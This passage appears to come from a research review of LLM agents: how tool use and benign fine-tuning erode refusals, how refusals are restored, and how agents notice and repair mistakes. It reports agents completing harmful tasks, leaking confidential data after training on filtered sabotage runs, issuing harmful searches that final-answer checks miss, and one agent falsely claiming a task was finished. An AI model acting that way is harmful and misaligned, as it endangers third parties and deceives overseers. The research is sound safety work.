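Access to tools can weaken refusals without any training. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. When the models had tools, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 13.6 to 18.1 per cent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that refusals in chat don't reliably carry over to tool calls.

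Fine-tuning on harmless tasks often weakens refusals further. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on ordinary web browsing or programming runs, then gave them harmful web tasks from WebDojo, their own benchmark, and harmful programming tasks from RedCode-Exec, which tests whether agents will run dangerous code.

| Model and type of task | Refused, before → after SFT | Completed, before → after SFT |
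|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 31.8% → 7.9% | 23.8% → 61.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 3.2% → 4.8% | 27.0% → 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.2% → 12.7% | 14.3% → 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 15.2% → 2.6% | 43.4% → 66.1% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 13.7% → 1.5% | 63.3% → 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 6.0% → 3.1% | 58.3% → 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 40.1% → 37.0% | 30.1% → 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 19.9% → 3.2% | 50.2% → 77.8% |

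The models completed more harmful tasks in all eight comparisons, but refused less often in only six. On the 63 web tasks, GLM-4 refused only one more task and Qwen2.5 only six more.

Much of the increase in completed tasks reflects greater ability. Llama completed 35 per cent of the harmful web tasks it didn't refuse before training, and 67 per cent afterwards. If it had kept its old refusal rate but completed the remaining tasks at its new rate, it would have finished about 46 per cent of all the tasks. It actually finished 24 per cent before training and 62 per cent after. By this rough estimate, lost refusals account for less than half of the rise. The gain in ability matters just as much for safety, because the original model often failed at harmful tasks it didn't refuse.

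The source of the training runs also matters. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on about 1,000 harmless tool-use runs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The trained agent leaked confidential information 15.5 per cent of the time in a test scenario, up from 4.6 per cent before training. The rate was 11.0 per cent with runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.3 per cent with ToolACE, a public collection. After training on sabotage runs with the harmful steps removed, the rate was 24.6 per cent, almost the same as with those steps left in. These results show misconduct rather than lost refusals, and they come from one model and one prompt, but they suggest that builders can't make a collection safe just by deleting its bad steps.

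RL has a less visible effect. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to answer harmless questions with a search tool. Under ordinary conditions, the trained models' refusal scores stayed within one point of the original models' scores, but their refusals broke down easily in stress tests. Even under ordinary conditions, the trained Llama model sent harmful search queries in 57 per cent of cases, and checking only its final answers would not reveal them.

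### Restoring refusals

Hahm and colleagues tried to restore refusals without retraining. All of Llama's refusals on WebDojo had begun with "I cannot", and fine-tuning had made such openings unlikely. When the researchers started every reply with "I can't", the agent refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent.

The paper's own method, PING, searches for a less drastic opening to the agent's reply. A language model proposes 100 candidates over 20 rounds, and PING scores each by how many harmless tasks the agent completes and how many harmful ones it refuses. The best openings raised refusals by an average of 68 points on web tasks and 45 on programming tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 2 points. Llama still refused only 36 per cent of the harmful programming tasks. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens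 requests, raised this to 39 per cent, while WildGuard alone reached 12. The researchers couldn't write the start of a closed model's reply, so they added text to the end of the user's prompt. This worked well for Gemini, but on web tasks Llama refused only 14 per cent of the time with the added text, compared with 79 per cent with an opening.

Developers can also train models directly on refusals. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote harmful and harmless requests based on sequences of actions that could serve either purpose. They paired the harmful requests with refusals and the harmless ones with completed runs, then tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

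| Model | Harmful tasks refused: original | With a prompt to refuse | After training | Harmless tasks refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 79.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 44.3% | 85.8% | 5.7% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% | 61.4% | 88.6% | 12.5% |

The prompt helped only models that already refused some requests. Training helped all three models, but the training data had to include both harmful and harmless requests. Without the harmful ones, Qwen2.5 lost most of the refusals it had gained, and without the harmless ones, its score on harmless tasks fell from 64 to about 35 per cent. Adding the prompt after training raised Qwen2.5's refusals of harmful tasks to 97.2 per cent, but the model also refused 29.0 per cent of harmless tasks.

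## Can agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

If Ms Duarte bought two kettles last week and the agent doesn't ask which one broke, it may refund the wrong one. To fix this, it has to notice that something is wrong, work out which step caused it, undo the effects and then finish the task. It can fail at any of these, for example by refunding the right kettle without reversing the first refund.

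Ordinary success rates don't separate noticing a mistake from repairing it. Agents solved about 30 per cent of the runs in which Rahman and colleagues' labellers found a first mistake, but some of those mistakes may not have needed repair. A direct test has to start many runs from a known mistake.

### Resuming after a mistake

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the tool-use survey) ran such a test in *CUA-Recovery* on agents that operate a simulated desktop computer with email, banking and shopping applications. They joined short tasks into longer workflows, in which later steps depended on values found earlier, and collected 619 failed runs by six agents. In each run, annotators marked the root cause, defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task would still have been solvable.

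The researchers repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes and replayed each run to as many as six points, from 0 to 25 steps after the root cause, which gave 2,250 starting states. The same agent then resumed from each state with its own history and the latest 20 screenshots. It could take up to 100 more steps and got no warning about the mistake. A language-model judge counted the mistake as noticed if the agent recognized any problem in the earlier work in its first three thoughts.

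| Agent | Short source tasks solved from a clean start | Mistakes noticed | Tasks completed after resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

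The ranges cover the six starting points, and a task counts as solved if at least one of three runs completes it. Success on the source tasks did not reliably predict how often an agent noticed its mistakes. Kimi-K3 solved two-thirds of the source tasks but noticed at most 18.5 per cent of its mistakes, while OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1 per cent and noticed up to 26.1 per cent. The drop in completed tasks is harder to interpret because scores would probably be lower even without the mistake. The workflows typically combine three source tasks, and the test includes only workflows that the agent had already failed.

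Even when agents noticed a mistake, they often left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most mistakes, 44.0 per cent, when it resumed five steps after the root cause, but it completed none of those tasks. On average across the six agents, 15.6 per cent of runs passed when the agent had noticed the mistake, compared with 12.2 per cent when it hadn't.

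Even the 3.4-point difference may not come from noticing mistakes, because the easiest mistakes to notice may also be the easiest to repair. These pass rates must also come from a looser check than the completion rates in the table, because both averages exceed the six agents' average completion rate at every starting point, and a single run can't succeed more often than the best of three.

An agent can succeed even when it is counted as unaware of its mistake. One reason is that the judge read only three thoughts, so the agent may have found the problem later. Another is that 23.5 per cent of the root causes were faults in stopping, such as running out of steps or declaring the task complete too early. With 100 more steps, an agent could overcome some of these just by carrying on.

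### Why a later start can raise awareness and lower success

A mistake often leaves no visible sign at first. In the failed runs, the first clear evidence appeared a median of 17 steps after the root cause. Of the runs where such evidence appeared, 60 per cent showed it only at the final step. For example, Kimi-K3 was asked to repeat a user's usual lunch order but failed to open the order history at step 3. The error became explicit at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

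As a run continues after a mistake, more work depends on it, so the agent has more chances to notice that something is wrong, but the cause becomes harder to find. An agent that resumes 25 steps after the root cause no longer has the screenshot of that step among its latest 20. When agents resumed 25 steps after the root cause instead of 20, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2 to 21.0 per cent, while its success fell from 25.5 to 18.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8's awareness rose from 18.8 to 27.3 per cent, and its success fell from 7.7 per cent to zero.

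A mistake may also become harder to repair once the agent has acted on it. EvoCUA-32B counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, entered nine as the number of trophies and placed the order. Before ordering, it could have fixed the mistake by changing one number, but afterwards it would have had to cancel the order or buy another trophy.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kimi-K3's awareness fell along with its success over the same interval. The starting points also cover different sets of failures, because the researchers left out runs that had ended or whose mistake had already become explicit. This reduced the number of states from 602 immediately after the root cause to 231 25 steps later. The groups for individual agents seem very small. Kimi-K3's fall from 23.1 to 9.1 per cent would match 3 successes in 13 followed by 1 in 11.

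Some agents also fail to use visible evidence. In another run, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. The screen showed an empty prompt, but the agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times. Keeping more screenshots would not have helped, because the latest one already showed the problem.

### Practice at recovering

To test whether training helps, Hu and colleagues collected 8,577 successful recoveries on 377 separate tasks. The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continued from a failed state with a hint that identified the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, a second hint added the evidence that contradicted the mistake, and a third also identified the affected data. A teacher model tried each remaining case once. The researchers kept the first continuation that passed the task's checks and removed the hint, so that the student learned to find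 the mistake without one.

They then fine-tuned one copy of the base model on these recoveries and another on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. The first three columns of results are for resumed runs, averaged over the starting points. Odysseys is a set of tasks on live websites outside the training environment.

| Training | Mistakes noticed | Partial credit | Tasks completed | Source tasks, clean start | Odysseys, clean start |
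|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on successful runs raised awareness by less than 4 points, while training on recovery runs raised it by about 15, so extra practice on the same workflows explains little of the gain. Recovery examples also train the model only on what follows an error, so they probably give more weight to the later stages of a task, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the result is strong evidence that agents learn to question earlier work mainly from examples in which that work is wrong.

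Even after recovery training, the model rarely completed a task when it resumed after a mistake. Training raised its success rate from 1.2 to 4.7 per cent when it resumed immediately after the root cause, but neither the original model nor the recovery-trained one completed any task when it resumed 20 or more steps later. Training helped much more when the model started from the beginning, perhaps because it caught mistakes before they spread. The resumed tasks are also unusually hard for this model, since it had already failed all of them.

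The recovery-trained model's skill carried over to other agents' mistakes. When both models started immediately after Kimi-K3's mistakes, the smaller, recovery-trained model completed 16.6 per cent of tasks and Kimi-K3 completed 11.6 per cent. When they started 20 steps after the mistakes, the recovery-trained model completed 15.2 per cent and Kimi-K3 completed 23.1 per cent.

### Other sources of recovery data

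Collecting and replaying real failures is laborious, and other researchers have tried different sources. *PALADIN* (2025) inserted tool failures into recorded runs. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did the same, but modelled the failures on errors that real tools had returned. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) saved the terminal as a failed agent had left it and had a stronger model repair the work. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) varied only how much of each teacher run the student trained on, since later parts of long runs contain more corrections.

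| Study | Source of the mistakes | Model | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PALADIN* | Injected tool failures, with repairs by GPT-5 | Gemma-3-12B | Recovered from 23.8% of failures | 89.7%, or 61.4% without help at run time |
| Dong and colleagues | Injected failures based on 24,510 real error messages | Qwen3-8B | 40.2% on five benchmarks; 12.3% with unreliable tools and users | 58.6%; 29.1% |
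| Xie and colleagues | The base model's own failed runs, repaired by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-9B | 20.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 25.8% after SFT, 34.8% after RL |
| Dang and colleagues | Whatever the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, met in its own runs | Qwen3-8B | 78 successful attempts when trained on 4,000 tokens per run | 111 with 12,000 tokens, 110 with 16,000 |

The gain in *PALADIN* depends heavily on a lookup at run time. When a tool fails, the system finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery action attached to it. Without this lookup, Llama-3.1-8B with recovery training recovered from 48.6 per cent of failures, about the same as a version trained only on successful runs (49.2 per cent). Recovery training still helped Gemma-3-12B without the lookup. It recovered from 61.4 per cent of failures, compared with 32.8 per cent when trained only on successful runs.

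GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the runs. Its grading guidelines listed the expected recovery strategies, so the scores partly measure how closely an agent follows those strategies. The paper also reports high recovery rates on unfamiliar errors, but these rates match the main results to within rounding for all four models, so they may not come from a separate test.

Dong and colleagues tested their agent on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with and without unreliable tools. Unreliable tools cut the original model's score from 26.2 to 14.1 per cent and the trained model's from 62.1 to 38.4 per cent, so the original kept 54 per cent of its score and the trained model kept 62 per cent. Most of the trained model's gain with unreliable tools came from being better at the tasks in general, since it would still have scored about 33 per cent if it had kept only 54 per cent of its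 score. On VitaBench, a harder test of everyday services, the original model kept 29 per cent of its score and the trained model kept 54 per cent, a clearer improvement in coping with failures.

Some of this training teaches agents to avoid mistakes more than to repair them. For their "self-reflection" examples, the researchers restored the environment to its state before the first wrong action and advised the model on what to do next. This removed the effects of the mistake, so the model had nothing to undo.

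Xie and colleagues had a teacher continue from the state in which a failed attempt had left the environment. They told the teacher that the attempt had failed but not which tests, so it had to inspect the terminal to find out. In the RL stage, the student both attempted tasks from the start and continued from its own recent failures. This version scored 34.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 28.0 per cent for ordinary RL, a difference of about six tasks out of 89.

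During this training, the student was told in its prompt that its previous attempt had failed, so it practised diagnosing and repairing failures without having to notice them. The benchmark runs started afresh with no such warning, and in them the student recovered from at most 32 per cent of errors of each type except misused commands. Its score on a 2025 mathematics contest also rose from 73.3 to 93.3 per cent, which suggests that some of the benefit was general.

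### Longer runs and persistence

Dang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each teacher run and gave each version eight attempts at every Terminal-Bench task. They sorted the successful attempts by whether the agent had recovered from an error or avoided it.

| Tokens used from each run | Successes after an error | Successes without the error | Training time |
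|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 61 | 17 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 72 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 82 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 83 | 27 | 51 hours |

With longer training runs, the agent more often recovered from an error and succeeded, but it also succeeded more often without making an error. Recoveries made up 78 per cent of successes with the shortest runs and about 75 per cent with the longest. Longer training runs therefore seem to have improved the agent overall without particularly helping it recover. The counts also exclude errors that led to failure, so they don't measure how likely the agent was to recover from an error.

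Beyond 12,000 tokens, the agent became more persistent without solving more tasks. The average length of successful attempts grew from 10.8 rounds to 12.7. The researchers suggest that late parts of runs vary so much that a model needs more examples to learn from them. They trained first on short beginnings of runs, then added only the later sections to which the resulting model already gave a high probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using half of the long runs gave 122 successes and took 23 per cent less time than ordinary training on all of them.

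### Do injected errors resemble real ones?

Injected tool failures can look realistic. Dong and colleagues recorded 177,700 tool replies across nine benchmarks, found 24,510 errors and grouped them into eight families. They then injected the families in roughly equal numbers, so rare errors appear more often in training than in use. This balance is sensible for training, but it means an agent's success under injected failures doesn't predict how often it will recover in use.

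A more serious difference is that a tool failure is usually obvious, while an agent's own wrong decision often produces a normal reply. If the kettle agent refunds the wrong order, the shop's system returns "Refund accepted", just as it would for the right one. Practice with timeouts does little to teach the agent to doubt that message.

On desktop tasks, the mistakes in training data can differ greatly from real failures. Hu and colleagues attributed 57.3 per cent of real failures to planning or perception and 19.1 per cent to execution, such as clicking the wrong control. They then labelled 100 runs from each of two existing training collections. Execution errors made up 71.2 per cent of the mistakes in GUI-Reflection, whose builders had injected them, and 84.3 per cent in AgentNet, where people had made them while demonstrating tasks. In both collections, the mistakes became visible almost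 immediately.

The exact gap depends on how one classifies the errors. The "perception" category includes actions that had no effect, which another researcher might call execution errors. Moving them would raise the real share of execution errors to about 32 per cent, still less than half the share in either collection. Injected failures are therefore useful for teaching agents to handle outages, but teaching them to handle their own mistakes in judgment requires examples from agents' own runs, which DAgger and related methods also collect.

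### Reflection and retries

The simplest way to make a prompted agent examine its work is to ask it to. Reflexion, a 2023 method, has an agent critique a failed attempt and keep the critique in context for the next attempt. In 2026, Dong and colleagues tested Reflexion on Qwen3-8B without further training. The model's average score across five benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 44.7 per cent. It improved on four of them, but its score on VitaBench fell from 11.4 to 6.8 per cent. When tools and users were unreliable, the average rose only from 12.3 to 13.7 per cent.

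The researchers point out that the model writing the critique is the same one that made the mistake. If a tool returns a well-formed but wrong result, the model is unlikely to contradict it. Reflexion was also designed for cases where an outside signal, such as a failed test, shows that an attempt has gone wrong. Without such a signal, the agent has to notice the failure before it can reflect on it. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents noticed their first mistake without any visible sign of failure only about one time in seven. Most of the other times they noticed it, they did so after an error message from the environment.

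Specific guidance from outside can help much more. One baseline in *PALADIN* had no recovery training but could look up a recovery instruction 70 per cent of the time. With Gemma-3-12B, it recovered from 76.3 per cent of tool failures, up from 23.8 per cent without the instructions. The recovery-trained model without its lookup recovered from 61.4 per cent, and the baseline with instructions also beat it for the other three models in the study. A table of instructions may therefore help more than training for failures that a builder can list in advance. The shop could tell its agent what to do when the order database times out, but it couldn't write an entry for every way of misreading a customer's request.

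Wang and colleagues warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent can carry out an action twice if it retries without checking whether the first attempt worked. When a refund request times out, for example, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through before the reply was lost. The agent should treat the result as unknown and check the payment record before retrying. The builder can also give each refund a unique identifier, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same identifier.

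### Rolling back

Some harnesses save checkpoints and return to an earlier one when a run goes wrong. If the harness restores only the files, the agent's context is still full of failed steps, which Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggests make further errors more likely. Restoring only the context leaves the files damaged. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both and keeps a separate memory of what the agent tried, so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

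The harness still has to decide when to go back and how far. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that stopping an attempt too early cuts off useful exploration, while stopping too late lets the damage grow. Its method discards facts specific to the abandoned attempt and keeps lessons that still apply. For example, if the kettle agent rolls back past a refund, it should forget the refund but remember that the shop refuses refunds after 30 days. The method improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on several long-task benchmarks.

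A harness can restore a folder or a copy of a database, but it can't unsend an email. For changes outside its control, it needs a compensating action, such as charging back a mistaken refund. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Planarian that takes snapshots of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. The system works only if those actions exist and succeed. Rollback can also create new problems. Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which restoring a checkpoint led to a double payment, because the rollback erased the agent's record of the first payment but didn't reverse the payment itself.

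### Checking an action before it runs

If a checker catches a bad action before the harness carries it out, there is nothing to undo. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a second model, the critic, examine each action proposed by a Qwen3-32B customer-service agent. If the critic objected, it gave the agent its reasons, and the agent could revise the action. The table averages results from retail, airline, telecom and telehealth tasks.

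| Critic | Success per attempt | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three prompted critics made the agent worse, mainly through false alarms. The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 flagged about two-thirds of correct actions as mistakes, which led the agent to make needless revisions. The fine-tuned critics flagged 15 to 18 per cent of correct actions. GPT-4.1 is an old model by 2026 standards, so newer prompted critics might do better.

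The trained critics learned from 2,500 runs on retail tasks. A team of larger models labelled every action as valid or faulty, and could see the correct sequence of actions where there was one. The critics saw only what the agent knew at that moment. When the critics objected to a faulty action, the agent corrected it in 82 to 88 per cent of cases, so this agent could usually repair a mistake that another model had found and explained.

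The trained critics increased the share of tasks the agent solved in all four attempts, but not the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Successes were therefore concentrated on fewer tasks, which the agent solved more reliably. For the shop, that could be better than occasional success on many kinds of request, provided it knows which kinds the agent handles well. The averages are somewhat fragile because telecom and telehealth have only 38 tasks between them but carry half the weight in each average.

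A critic can also interfere with an agent that has already learned from critiques. Saeidi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4B agent on successful runs that included the critic's comments. The agent solved 16.5 per cent of retail tasks in all four attempts when working alone, but only 9.6 per cent with the 4B critic checking its actions. In telecom, the 8B agent did better with an 8B critic, solving 27.8 per cent of tasks compared with 11.1 per cent alone, though that is a difference of about three tasks out of 18.

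In the same study, the trained 8B critic beat PALADIN's recovery method by 20.9 points per attempt. This fits the difference in their training data. PALADIN's examples teach it to respond when a tool breaks, while these customer-service tasks mostly test whether an agent chooses a permitted and correct action.

### Choosing among finished runs

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion weights, to read a run and label each step as correct or incorrect. It first learned from explanations that matched the human labels, then improved through RL. Because most steps are correct, a verifier that never finds fault can look accurate. To prevent this, the researchers based the reward for a faulty run on a product,

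$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Labelling every step correct makes $R_i$ zero, so the product is zero as well. An average of the two shares would have given the same lazy answer 0.5.

They then used Scout to pick the attempt it rated most likely to be correct from several finished attempts at the same task. With about five attempts per task, this raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8 per cent, the single-attempt rate of Claude Opus 4.6, to 90.2 per cent. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, to pick gave 84.3 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout raised success from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent, but the practical gain was small because another agent in the comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8 per cent in one attempt.

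General models were less suitable as judges partly because they made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 flagged 82 per cent of the coding runs that contained a mistake, but about two in five of the runs it flagged contained no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 32 per cent of the faulty runs.

Selection improves the result a user receives without repairing any run. Scout picks an attempt that has already succeeded, and if every attempt fails, so does its choice. Its best possible score is therefore pass@k. The user also pays for every attempt, and each must run in its own copy of the environment, because five attempts on the shop's live system could give Ms Duarte five refunds before Scout evaluated any of them.

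Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also watch a run in progress and stop the agent at its first mistake, since agents often miss their own mistakes. They tested Scout only on finished runs, where the record showed what happened after each step. During a live run, Scout would have to judge the latest action without that evidence, and a false alarm could disrupt a run that was going well, as GPT-4.1's objections did.
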